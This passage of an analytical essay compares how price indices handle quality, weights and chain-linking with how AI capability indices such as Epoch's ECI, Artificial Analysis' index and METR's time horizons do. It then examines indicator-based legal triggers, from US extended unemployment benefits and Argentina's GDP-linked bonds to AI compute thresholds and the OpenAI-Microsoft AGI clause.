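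Statisticians can find that $30 in several ways. If both machines are on sale at the same time, they can treat the price difference as the value of the difference in quality. The manufacturer may be able to say what the improvements cost to make. Statisticians can also use a hedonic method, comparing the prices of many models to estimate what buyers pay for each feature. As a post on the blog Conversable Economist explains, the American consumer price index for computers fell by about three-quarters between 2005 and 2018. The index tracks the price of a machine with the features of a standard 2005 computer, which hardly anyone in 2018 would have wanted, and the prices buyers actually paid for computers did not fall by that much.

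The same post applies the method to AI, using work by the economists Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey. American AI computing capacity has grown by more than 200% a year, while the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year. Those rates imply that quality-adjusted output grows at least ninefold a year, and the post's figure is more than twentyfold. The benefit to users may grow more slowly, because extra speed may be worth little to them beyond some point and a hedonic method focuses on what the product can do.

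*Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) points out that many AI services improve while their price stays the same, but traditional price indices often assume that a product's characteristics are stable. If a $20 subscription buys a much better model this year than last, its quality-adjusted price has fallen, but statisticians can't calculate by how much without a measure of the model's improvement, which capability indices are meant to provide.

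### The Mitchell Committee

Quality was at the centre of a wartime dispute over American wages. In July 1942 the National War Labor Board, which controlled pay increases, adopted the Little Steel formula. It allowed general increases of up to 15% over January 1941 wages, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' cost-of-living index had risen by about 15% between then and May 1942. Prices continued to rise, but the board kept the 15% limit.

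The unions attacked the index in a January 1944 report by George Meany of the American Federation of Labor and R. J. Thomas of the Congress of Industrial Organizations. The report estimated that living costs rose 43.5% from January 1941 to December 1943, compared with the bureau's figure of 23.4%. The unions argued that shops had stopped stocking cheap lines, that clothes wore out sooner, and that workers who had moved to crowded war-production towns faced costs not reflected in the prices of a fixed list of goods.

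A technical committee of Simon Kuznets, Margaret Reid and its head, the economist Wesley Mitchell, reviewed the evidence. It found the bureau's work competent and rejected the unions' estimate, but agreed that there were hidden price increases. Officials then estimated that lower quality, the disappearance of cheap goods and similar factors would add at most three or four points to the index by September 1944. For a time the bureau printed this estimate in a note beside the index, but it did not change the index. The government kept the wage formula.

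Part of the dispute was about the name. Many workers understood "cost of living" to mean what they had to spend, which had risen because of income tax and moving expenses as well as prices. The index measured the prices of what moderate-income families in large cities had typically bought before the war. In 1945 the bureau gave it a more accurate name, the Consumers' Price Index for Moderate-Income Families in Large Cities, but this did not help workers whose wages depended on the index.

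### The Boskin Commission

Fifty years later, critics complained that the index rose too fast. By then the government used it to raise Social Security pensions and income tax brackets each year, so a lower figure would reduce spending and increase revenue without Congress voting for either. In 1995 the Senate Finance Committee appointed five economists, chaired by Michael Boskin of Stanford, to study the index.

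The commission reported in December 1996 that the index overstated the rise in the cost of living by about 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. It attributed 0.4 points to substitution (the problem in the bread and meat example), 0.1 to shoppers moving to discount stores, and 0.6 to new products and improvements in quality. The commission calculated that if the bias continued for a decade, it would add $148 billion to the federal deficit in 2006 and $691 billion to the national debt by then.

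Critics concentrated on the 0.6-point estimate. Two of the bureau's own economists, Brent Moulton and Karin Moses, calculated that quality adjustments had already taken about 1.8 points off measured inflation in 1995, far more than many people had assumed. This made it harder to argue that the bureau was ignoring quality, though it did not prove that the adjustments were large enough.

Dean Baker, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, objected that if a bias of this size had persisted for long, Americans in the past would have been implausibly poor. Over forty years, 1.1 points a year compounds to about 55%, so American families in the mid-1950s would have been about a third poorer than the official figures implied. Defenders of the estimate could reply that the bias might have been smaller then, or that people really were that poor without later medicines and appliances. Neither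 side could check its answer against a true cost of living.

The evidence for the substitution part was much better, since it follows from comparing formulas. In January 1999 the bureau began using a geometric mean to combine prices within most narrow categories, which allows for some switching between similar goods. In the bread and meat example, this method gives 1.22 instead of 1.25. The bureau expected the change to lower measured inflation by about 0.2 percentage points a year. Congress never enacted the full 1.1-point correction.

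### The Epoch Capabilities Index

People who build AI capability indices also have to choose weights and deal with changing products, but they have no household survey to base the weights on. Epoch AI estimates them statistically instead. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that allows examiners to compare students who sat different exams.

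The first step is to collect scores. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks, and most models have taken only some of them. Epoch then assumes that each model has a single capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises as capability increases. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's ECI goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is better for separating models near 145, but it stops being useful sooner, because a gain of only about 13 ECI points raises the expected score from 20% to 80%, compared with about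 35 points on WeirdML.

Epoch then estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the scores. This is possible because some models have been tested on several benchmarks, and their scores show which benchmarks are harder. Finally, Epoch rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. These two numbers are arbitrary, and the scale has no maximum.

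Epoch AI publishes a 90% credible interval for the score of every AI model except the two anchor models, whose scores are fixed. Each interval contains the true score with 90% probability if the statistical model is right, and it describes a position relative to the anchors. In a table Epoch published in mid-2026, apparently from an earlier version of the calculation, Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 (158.2 to 169.2) and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 (158.4 to 170.3), so the table gave no real basis for ranking one above the other.

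Both ranges extend about three times as far above the score as below it, as one would expect near the top of the scale. When a model gets nearly everything right, its scores establish a minimum for its capability but give little idea of how much higher it might be. Epoch now includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. This excludes models that the benchmarks can't measure precisely, but if enough benchmarks saturate, the index may have to leave out the best model.

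The ECI assumes that each model has a single capability. This is a strong assumption, but it has some support, because models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared model rankings across 15 benchmarks and found an average correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. However, a highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being excellent in its own field.

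### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, uses a weighted average. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of its index, which combines nine evaluations in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Each category counts for 25% of the index, and the company sets the weights of the evaluations within each category. In coding, for example, FrontierCode, a test of changes to real software projects, counts for 15% of the index and Terminal-Bench for 10%.

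Most evaluations produce a percentage that goes straight into the average. AA-Briefcase, which gives models long office projects, needs an extra step. Other AI models judge pairs of submissions, and Artificial Analysis combines these comparisons with marks for completing the task into an Elo rating, the type of score used in chess. It then subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. A rating of 1,000 becomes 0.25, and since AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, this adds 3.75 points to the index. A rating of 2,500 or more would add the full 15 points, though the company may change the scale as models improve.

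The weights of individual questions differ even more than those of the tests. Forty research problems in physics together count for 10% of the index, and accuracy on 3,000 factual questions counts for another 10%. One physics problem therefore affects the index as much as 75 factual questions.

Artificial Analysis ran some models more than ten times on earlier versions of the index and estimated a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1%. Repeating the tests shows how much chance affects a score, but not how much the score would change with other tasks, weights or graders. In August 2026 the company upgraded the models that grade the answers, among other changes, and scores rose slightly (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

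### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, expresses capability in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model should have a 50% chance of completing. It does not measure how long the model itself takes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR hires professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It runs the AI model six times on each task, checks for cheating, and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time. If p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes, the equation is

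ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Suppose a is 6 and b is 1. The right-hand side is zero when t is 64, which makes p 50%, so the time horizon is 64 minutes. The expected success rate is 73% on 32-minute tasks and 27% on 128-minute tasks. The 80% horizon is about 25 minutes.

Most people understand an hour better than an ECI point, but METR can report AI capability in hours only by tying every result to how long people take on the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of METR's 228 tasks had no valid human timing, so their times are expert judgements. They also fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are not much easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both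 are tenfold increases.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Accounting for failed human attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Errors that affect all tasks alike mostly cancel out when comparing models, much as a price index can measure inflation well even if its collectors always visit slightly expensive shops. One possible exception is that METR may have used stronger experts for the harder tasks, which the reanalysis could not test.

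METR ran short of tasks long enough to measure the most capable models. In January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, an essay by a METR researcher (Cotra, 2026), reports that by March the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Analysis choices also began to affect the estimates more. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

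The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article drawing partly on The Information, reports that the new task set includes much longer tasks. It puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about one working week, with horizons doubling roughly every 3.6 months. It describes the new tasks' lengths as estimates, which is understandable because timing several experts on a task that takes weeks would be slow and expensive.

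### How much the weights matter

Suppose a new model raises the score on benchmark A from 90 to 95 and on benchmark B from 10 to 40. With equal weights, the index rises by (5 + 30) / 2, or 17.5 points. If A gets three-quarters of the weight, the index rises by 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 30, or 11.25 points. Changing the weights alone reduces the measured progress by more than a third.

The choice of weights can also change which model comes first. If one model scores 95 on A and 30 on B, and another scores 85 on A and 50 on B, the second leads by 67.5 to 62.5 with equal weights, but the first leads by 78.75 to 76.25 when A gets three-quarters of the weight.

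Averaging percentages is also a choice to treat a point as equally valuable anywhere on the scale, whereas in the ECI's formula a point's value depends on where it falls. Going from 90% to 95% on benchmark A halves the number of failures and is a gain of 0.75 units on the formula's logistic scale. Going from 10% to 40% on benchmark B is a gain of 1.79 units. If the two benchmarks have the same slope, the improvement on A counts for about two-fifths as much as the improvement on B, compared with a sixth as much in a simple average.

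A price index gets its weights from what households buy. The nearest AI equivalent is probably the set of indices in Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology*, each covering one profession or field, such as law or healthcare. These indices weight each capability by how often real work in that field requires it. This makes sense for an employer choosing a model but would suit a safety regulator badly, because a dangerous ability may matter a great deal even if hardly anyone uses it.

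Epoch AI's index may estimate how much each benchmark reveals about general capability, but people still choose which benchmarks to include. In *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, one of the index's developers described a plan to let users choose their own set of benchmarks and see how the scores change. That would at least show which conclusions depend on the choice.

### Saturation and chain-linking

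Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. *The Benchmark Ceiling*, by Mark Esposito and Liu Zhang, formalizes what happens then. They write a model's score as its true quality, plus any systematic bias, plus random noise divided by the benchmark's validity. If validity halves, the typical size of the noise doubles.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* defines a benchmark's validity by how well each question separates the leading models. A question does this best when its difficulty is close to what those models can manage, and less well if developers have trained on it or something similar. As models improve, the easy questions stop separating them and fewer hard ones remain useful, so a benchmark with thousands of questions can depend on a few dozen.

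Esposito and Zhang also argue that replacement benchmarks become more expensive, because only a few experts can write questions that the best models fail and then verify the answers. A company that builds a good benchmark will tend to spend too little on it, because regulators, customers and rivals share the benefit of the results. The general argument is convincing, but the size of the effect depends on how steeply the costs rise, which they assume in their model. Their supporting evidence on the pay of expert evaluators comes from micro1, a company that supplies such evaluators to AI developers.

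When a new benchmark replaces a saturated one, scores from before and after the change are not comparable. Price statisticians deal with a similar problem by chain-linking. Suppose an index stands at 104 in June, when a new television replaces an old one. The statistician collects the new television's price in June and again in July. If it rises by 1%, the index goes to 104 × 1.01, or 105.04, and the difference between the two televisions' prices isn't counted as inflation.

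The AI equivalent is to test the same models on the old and new versions and use the difference in their scores to join the series. Artificial Analysis' change from version 4.0 to 4.1 in June 2026 shows how badly a simple link can work. The older scores below come from lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), a Chinese site's copy of the rankings from the end of May, and the newer ones from the announcement by Artificial Analysis (2026).

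| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 | 56 | −5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | −11 |

Linking the versions through either of the top two models would add 5 points to every new score, while linking them through Kimi K2.6 would add 11. Multiplying instead of adding doesn't remove the discrepancy, since the new scores are about 92% of the old ones for the top two models and 80% for Kimi K2.6. Without any link, readers can easily misjudge progress. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 in August, only 2 points above Claude Opus 4.8's score in May, but 7 points above Opus 4.8's score under version 4.1.

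Chain-linking works better for prices because a 1% rise means the same thing for either television, whereas a point on one benchmark has no fixed value on another. The ECI's joint estimate is a better link because it allows tests to differ in difficulty and slope. Suppose two models score 90% and 95% on an old test, and 30% and 45% on a new one. The first model's score on the old test is 3 times its score on the new one, but the second model's is 2.1 times, so no single ratio links the tests. On the logistic scale, the gap between the two tests is almost the same for both models, at 3.0 and 3.1 units. A third model that scores 60% on the new test should therefore score about 97% on the old one.

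That calculation still depends on both tests measuring the same ability. If the old test consists of exam questions and the new one of week-long projects, scores from models that took both can show which test is harder, but not that progress on one is equivalent to progress on the other. Linking the tests also requires models that score in the middle of both scales. If the old models all fail the new test and the new models all pass the old one, there are almost no useful scores for linking the two.

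Even for prices, a chained index can show a change that didn't happen. Suppose that in a third year meat falls back to $2 and the household goes back to 10 loaves and 5 pounds. The first Laspeyres link is 1.25, and the second, using the 14 loaves and 3 pounds of the middle year, is 20/23, or about 0.87. Multiplied together, they give 1.09, a 9% rise, although prices are back where they started. Two Fisher links give exactly 1. Statisticians found this kind of error by checking a chain against a direct comparison of the first and last years. The same check on a capability index would require running the newest models on the oldest tests, but nearly all of those models would pass.

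Joint estimation has a different drawback. As Epoch AI explains, a model's ECI can shift slightly when new results arrive, even if nobody has tested that model again. GPT-5 nano scores 138.8 in one Epoch table and 140.9 in another. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, by contrast, revises its main consumer price index after publication only to correct errors, because pensions and contracts depend on the figure. It also publishes a chained index that allows for substitution more fully, and revises that one for months as household spending data come in.

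## Turning a number into an obligation

When an index's past values are revised, researchers can rerun their analysis, but a benefit office can't redo payments it has already made. Anyone who writes an indicator into a law or contract therefore has to decide how to handle revisions as well as where to put the threshold.

Suppose a government promises a grant to any region where unemployment exceeds 8%. The promise includes an indicator and a threshold, but officials still don't know enough to pay anyone. They need a time window, since the rate may be 8.2% in March and 7.7% in April. They also need to know which version of the data to use, because the statistical office may publish 8.1% and later revise it to 7.9%. The rule has to state the consequence, including when the grant starts and stops, and give someone the authority to certify that a region qualifies.

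### Extended unemployment benefits

Most American states pay regular unemployment insurance for up to 26 weeks. Under a 1970 federal law, people who use it up can draw extended benefits if unemployment in their state is unusually high. The rules use two unemployment rates. The insured rate is the number of people claiming regular benefits divided by the number of workers the insurance covers, and states calculate it weekly from their own records. The total rate is the monthly survey-based rate from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

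The tests below come from the U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal-State Unemployment Compensation Program* (2016), a regulation that codified the department's existing practice for the total unemployment rate.

| Indicator | Threshold | Look-back test | Extra weeks | In state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured rate, 13-week average | 5% | At least 120% of the average for the same weeks in the previous two years | Up to 13 | Required |
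| Insured rate, 13-week average | 6% | None | Up to 13 | Optional |
| Total rate, 3-month average | 6.5% | At least 110% of the rate for the same months in either of the previous two years | Up to 13 | Optional |
| Total rate, 3-month average | 8% | Same 110% test | Up to 20 | Comes with the 6.5% option |

The look-back tests restrict extended benefits to states where unemployment is rising as well as high. In a long slump, this can exclude states where conditions are no better. If a state's unemployment rate stays at 10% for three years, its current rate is 100% of the earlier rates, so the state fails the 110% test. In December 2010 Congress temporarily let states also compare the current rate with the rate from a third earlier year.

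Benefits begin in the third week after a state meets a test and end three weeks after it no longer meets any of the tests in its law. Either status must then last at least 13 weeks, which prevents benefits from repeatedly starting and stopping when the rate is close to the threshold.

For the total rate, the Labor Department makes the determination using the first figure that the Bureau of Labor Statistics releases, even if the bureau later revises it. For the insured rate, the head of the state's own agency makes the determination and sends it to the department for acceptance. States have three weeks to correct an insured rate.

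Even the rounding method can determine whether a state passes. If a state's total rate is 8.0% and was 7.3% a year earlier, the ratio is 1.0959. Until April 2011 the department dropped everything after the second decimal place, giving 109%, so the state would have failed that comparison. It now passes because the department rounds the ratio to 110%. The department reasoned that a rate estimated from a sample is imprecise anyway, and that the bureau already rounded its own figures.

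The choice of indicator has mattered much more. Few states met the insured-rate tests in the recession of the early 1990s, so Congress added the total-rate option in 1992. States were slow to adopt it. During the periods of high unemployment that began in 1991 and 2001, extended benefits were available in only about 3% of the state-months the department counted. Between 2007 and 2011 the figure was over 40%, mainly because many states adopted the option once the federal government began paying the whole cost.

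The U.S. Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020* (2020), a weekly list of each state's figures, shows the difference in early December of that year.

| State | Insured rate | Total rate | Total rate as a share of the year before | Extended benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | 2.60% | 7.0% | 194% | Ended 17 October |
| Arizona | 4.78% | 6.9% | 150% | Ending 12 December |
| Alaska | 6.88% | 6.8% | 110% | 20-week period ending 12 December |

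Arkansas and Arizona had total unemployment rates high enough to pass the 6.5% test, but their benefits ended because they were not using that test. Alaska's rate was slightly lower, at 6.8%. It was losing its 20 weeks of benefits because its rate was below 8%, but it still qualified for 13 weeks.

The insured rate is also a seriously flawed guide to when people need extra weeks of benefits, because it counts only claims for regular benefits. People who use those up drop out of the numerator, so the rate can fall because they have been unemployed for too long to be counted. *Why Extended UI Benefits Turned Off Early in 33 States* describes how benefits that had begun automatically in nearly every state in 2020 stopped while long-term unemployment was high, and notes that an automatic stabiliser should do the opposite.

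### Benefits that rested on mistaken figures

State unemployment rates are less reliable than the national one, because the monthly survey reaches few households in each state and statisticians have to supplement it with a model. Years later, better data may show that a state should have received more or fewer weeks of benefits, but under the first-release rule nobody changes the payments.

In *The Macro Effects of Unemployment Benefit Extensions* (2019), Chodorow-Reich, Coglianese and Karabarbounis used these mistakes to study whether longer benefits raise unemployment. A simple comparison of states can't answer that question, because the law gives longer benefits to states that already have high unemployment. So the economists applied the benefit rules to the revised figures to calculate how many weeks each state would have offered if officials had known those figures at the time. The difference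 between the actual and recalculated weeks came from measurement error, not from local economic conditions.

One of their examples compares Louisiana and Wisconsin in the spring of 2013. According to the figures available then, unemployment was 5.9% in Louisiana and 6.9% in Wisconsin. A temporary federal programme provided 14 more weeks of unemployment benefits in states with rates of at least 6%, so only Wisconsin qualified. The revised data put both states at 6.9%.

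Chodorow-Reich and colleagues followed many such cases and found that unemployment hardly rose afterward in states that had received extra weeks of benefits by mistake. They estimated that the benefit extensions of the Great Recession, which took the maximum from 26 weeks to 99, raised the unemployment rate by at most 0.3 percentage points.

This is strong evidence about extensions like those that errors produce, which usually last a few months and affect one state at a time. It may not apply to a long national extension, because people and employers may respond differently to one they expect to last. Hagedorn, Karahan and colleagues had found a much larger effect in *Unemployment Benefits and Unemployment in the Great Recession* (2013), which compared neighbouring counties on either side of state borders.

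The Louisiana case also shows the harm in treating a first estimate as final. People there lost up to 14 weeks of benefits because of an error of one percentage point. But if payments followed the revisions, some states would have to reclaim money from people who had already spent it, and others would send cheques years after the recipients had found work. The first-release rule is probably right for a benefit that people need immediately, but it is a weaker choice for a duty that lasts for years, because there is time to correct a mistake.

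### Argentina's GDP-linked securities

At the end of 2001 Argentina suspended payments on more than $80 billion of government debt. In the negotiations that followed, the government forecast long-run growth of about 3% a year, while some creditors expected 4.5% or 5% and thought Argentina could afford to repay more. The two sides compromised on a new security that would pay extra if the creditors turned out to be right about growth. Argentina issued it in 2005 and again in 2010.

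The contract included a table of "base case" GDP for every year from 2005 to 2034, in constant 1993 prices. Holders would receive a payment for a given year only if it met three conditions:

- GDP was above the base case for that year.
- GDP had grown faster than the base case since the year before.
- The payment would not take the total above 48% of the security's face amount.

If all three conditions were met, holders shared 5% of the amount by which GDP exceeded the base case, converted to current prices. An early draft had only the first condition. The negotiators added the growth condition after realising that, following a few good years, the securities might pay out even when growth was below trend. By 2023 Argentina had paid about $10 billion. It paid nothing for 2009 or 2012, when growth was 0.85% and 1.9%, and nobody disputed that.

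The indicator was real GDP as published by INDEC, the national statistical institute, which was attached to the Ministry of Economy. INDEC therefore produced the figure that determined what the government owed. (Its consumer price index was in dispute as well.)

By 2013 the 1993 base year was twenty years old, well beyond the five to ten years that international guidance recommends between rebasings. The International Monetary Fund had been pressing Argentina to rebase, partly because it believed the old methods overstated GDP. INDEC had published figures for the first three quarters of 2013 in 1993 prices. On 27 March 2014 it published the full-year figure in 2004 prices, and it never released one in 1993 prices. In 2004 prices, GDP had grown by 2.93%, according to the data available later that year. In December the government announced that growth had fallen short of the required 3.22%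 and that it would pay nothing for 2013.

Rebasing can change growth rates a great deal, because it changes how much each industry counts and which activities statisticians include. Growth in 2008 was 6.76% in the 1993 series and 3.10% in the 2004 series. The people who drafted the contract had expected rebasing and provided for it. Once INDEC stopped using 1993 prices, the base case for each year had to be multiplied by a fraction:

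GDP for "such" year in new prices / GDP for "such" year in 1993 prices

The parties disagreed about which year this meant. The government said it meant 2012, the last year before the change, and that one fraction applied to the whole table until the next rebasing. Multiplying every year's figure by the same number doesn't change the growth rates, so the threshold for 2013 stayed at 3.22%.

The investors said that each year had its own fraction. On that reading, the new prices cancel out. Write N for GDP in new prices, O for GDP in 1993 prices and B for the base case in the original table. The first condition becomes

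N > B × N / O

which is the same as O > B. The growth condition simplifies in the same way, so the securities pay if, and only if, they would have paid without any rebasing. The growth threshold in new prices then changes every year:

1 + threshold = (1 + base case growth) × (1 + growth in N) / (1 + growth in O)

Guillermo Nielsen, who had led the government's debt restructuring but had since left government, said publicly in 2014 that the adjusted threshold was about 1.38% and that Argentina should pay. With base case growth of 3.22% and new-price growth of 2.93%, that threshold implies that GDP grew by about 4.8% in the old series, well above what the contract required.

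Four investors sued in London, relying on their reading of the contract and arguing in the alternative that the government had acted in bad faith in producing the March 2014 figures. In *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another*, the trial judge, Picken (2023), agreed with their reading of the contract. Picken declined to consider the bad-faith claim, writing that this was unnecessary and that it would be undesirable to decide so serious an allegation against a sovereign state without needing to, so the judgment leaves open whether anybody manipulated the figures. The award was €1.33 billion, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Court of Appeal rules on construction of securities* (2024), a note from the chambers of one of the investors' barristers.

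The Court of Appeal dismissed Argentina's appeal in June 2024. The leading judgment in *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* (Popplewell, 2024) relied mostly on the words of the contract. The denominator was GDP "in constant 1993 prices", and the contract did not replace 1993 with a later year after further rebasings or name 2012 or any other single year as the one to use.

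Argentina had some good arguments. Under the investors' reading, payments until 2035 would depend on a picture of the economy from 1993, and INDEC would have to keep calculating a series it had no other use for. The experts agreed that no statistical office had ever done this. Argentina's expert also described a scenario in which the securities would pay out after a 10% fall in GDP, but this required the two series to differ by 13.3 percentage points in a single year, and since 1950 they had never differed by more than about 3.5. Popplewell accepted that the government's version might have been better in several respects, but it was not the version the parties had written.

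The judgment also explains why investors might have preferred an outdated series. The government decided when to rebase. It had the data to publish figures for 2013 in 1993 prices and could have introduced the new series a year later, but then it would have owed the payment. A duty to act in good faith would stop the government from choosing a date improperly, but not from considering the cost when choosing between two reasonable dates. Investors who tied the test to 1993 prices gave up some accuracy but no longer had to trust the government's choice of date.

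The UK Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2024 (Buenos Aires Times, 2024). Argentina had still not settled the matter by late June 2026, when *Tras cerrar el capítulo holdouts, el Gobierno queda frente a frente* (Maza, 2026) described possible renewed talks over the London judgment, along with new claims. A separate group of hedge funds sued in New York over similar securities. A judge threw out their case in 2024 because they hadn't met the conditions for suing, including support from holders of at least 25% of the securities (Bloomberg Law, *Hedge Funds Revive Dispute Over Argentina GDP-Linked Securities*, 2026). They sued again in January 2026.

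### Compute thresholds in the EU and three American states

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that the model will pass it. In the same notification, the provider can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties for models with systemic risk continue to apply.

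A model can also come under those duties without passing 10^25. The Commission can designate one on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, using criteria in an annex to the Act that include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

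Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a higher threshold of 10^26 operations. Any developer that has trained a model above this threshold, or begun to, is a "frontier developer" and must publish certain information when it releases such a model and report critical safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks.

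New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow a similar pattern. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that New York has opened registration for large frontier developers before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's law takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers.

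| Part | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Training compute, or the Commission's criteria | Training compute and revenue | Training compute and revenue | Broadly as in California |
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP (none for the other criteria) | 10^26 operations; $500 million for the fuller duties | 10^26 operations and $500 million | Broadly as in California |
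| Time window | All training so far | All training so far; revenue in the previous calendar year | Annual revenue | Annual revenue |
| Data version | Provider's estimate, within 30% | Developer's own figure | Developer's own figure | Developer's own figure |
| Main consequence | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Published framework; incident reports within 15 days | Published framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Published framework; annual audits from 2028 |
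| Who certifies | Provider notifies, Commission decides | Developer | Developer, which registers with the state | Developer, with outside audits later |

A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the European threshold but well below the American ones. The state laws also spare small companies the fuller duties, based on the previous year's revenue, so those duties can lag behind a company's growth. Suppose a Californian developer earned $300 million in 2026 and finishes training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in March 2027. It is a frontier developer, but it does not need to publish a risk framework in 2027. If it earns $900 million that year, the fuller duties begin in January 2028, when the model may already have been in use for months.

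The weakest part of these triggers is certification. In the unemployment system, one public body estimates the total unemployment rate and another declares the result. Under all four AI laws, the company that would bear the duty makes the first calculation. The Commission can question the company and override its answer, which gives it more control than a state that learns of a model only when the developer reports it. Illinois's audits will involve outsiders, but only for developers already above the thresholds.

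AI laws also have less need for a rule that ends the duties, because the compute already used to train a model can't fall the way unemployment does after a recession. In California, a developer can stop being "large" if its revenue drops, while in the EU it has to persuade the Commission that the model's classification is no longer justified. Keeping the duties in place may be reasonable for a model that remains dangerous, but it makes less sense for an old model that newer and cheaper ones have overtaken. A later change to the threshold would have to address such models.

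*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, argues, like Heim and Koessler, that compute should be used only to select models for closer examination. The European law comes closest to this. Passing 10^25 FLOP leads to testing, and developers can use the results to argue for an exemption. In California, by contrast, large developers must publish frameworks that explain how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, including any thresholds they use. Companies that cross the state's compute threshold must therefore write their own capability triggers, and they choose the indicator, set the threshold and judge the result themselves.

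### The AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft tried to make a contract depend directly on capability. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to use its technology, but those rights excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it.

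This trigger had a consequence worth many billions of dollars but almost none of the other parts. The definition did not specify which work counted, how to value it, how many jobs made up "most", or what evidence the board should use. The board also belonged to OpenAI, which stood to gain from the declaration, so Microsoft could hardly treat it as a neutral judge, even though the board also had a duty to OpenAI's mission.

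In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed a year earlier on a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. Accountants can work with profits more easily than with a philosophical definition. But profits depend on prices, competition and costs as well as on what a model can do, so a capable model sold cheaply might never meet the test.

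The companies changed the arrangement again in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. The declaration would also have less effect, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if the panel confirmed AGI. The panel's decision would still affect Microsoft's access to confidential research methods and the date when OpenAI could stop sharing revenue with Microsoft.

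In April 2026 the companies removed most of the remaining terms that depended on AGI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030 regardless of its technology's progress, subject to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Judging by the companies' public statements, a declaration of AGI would no longer change either. The companies had first improved how AGI would be certified, then replaced the indicator with fixed dates. These dates don't measure AI progress, but both companies can plan around them and have no grounds to dispute them.

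A company that wants certainty about revenue can accept a date in place of a capability test. Few governments could do the same, because a regulator who fears a dangerous capability needs to know whether a model has it.

### Case-by-case decisions and limits on growth

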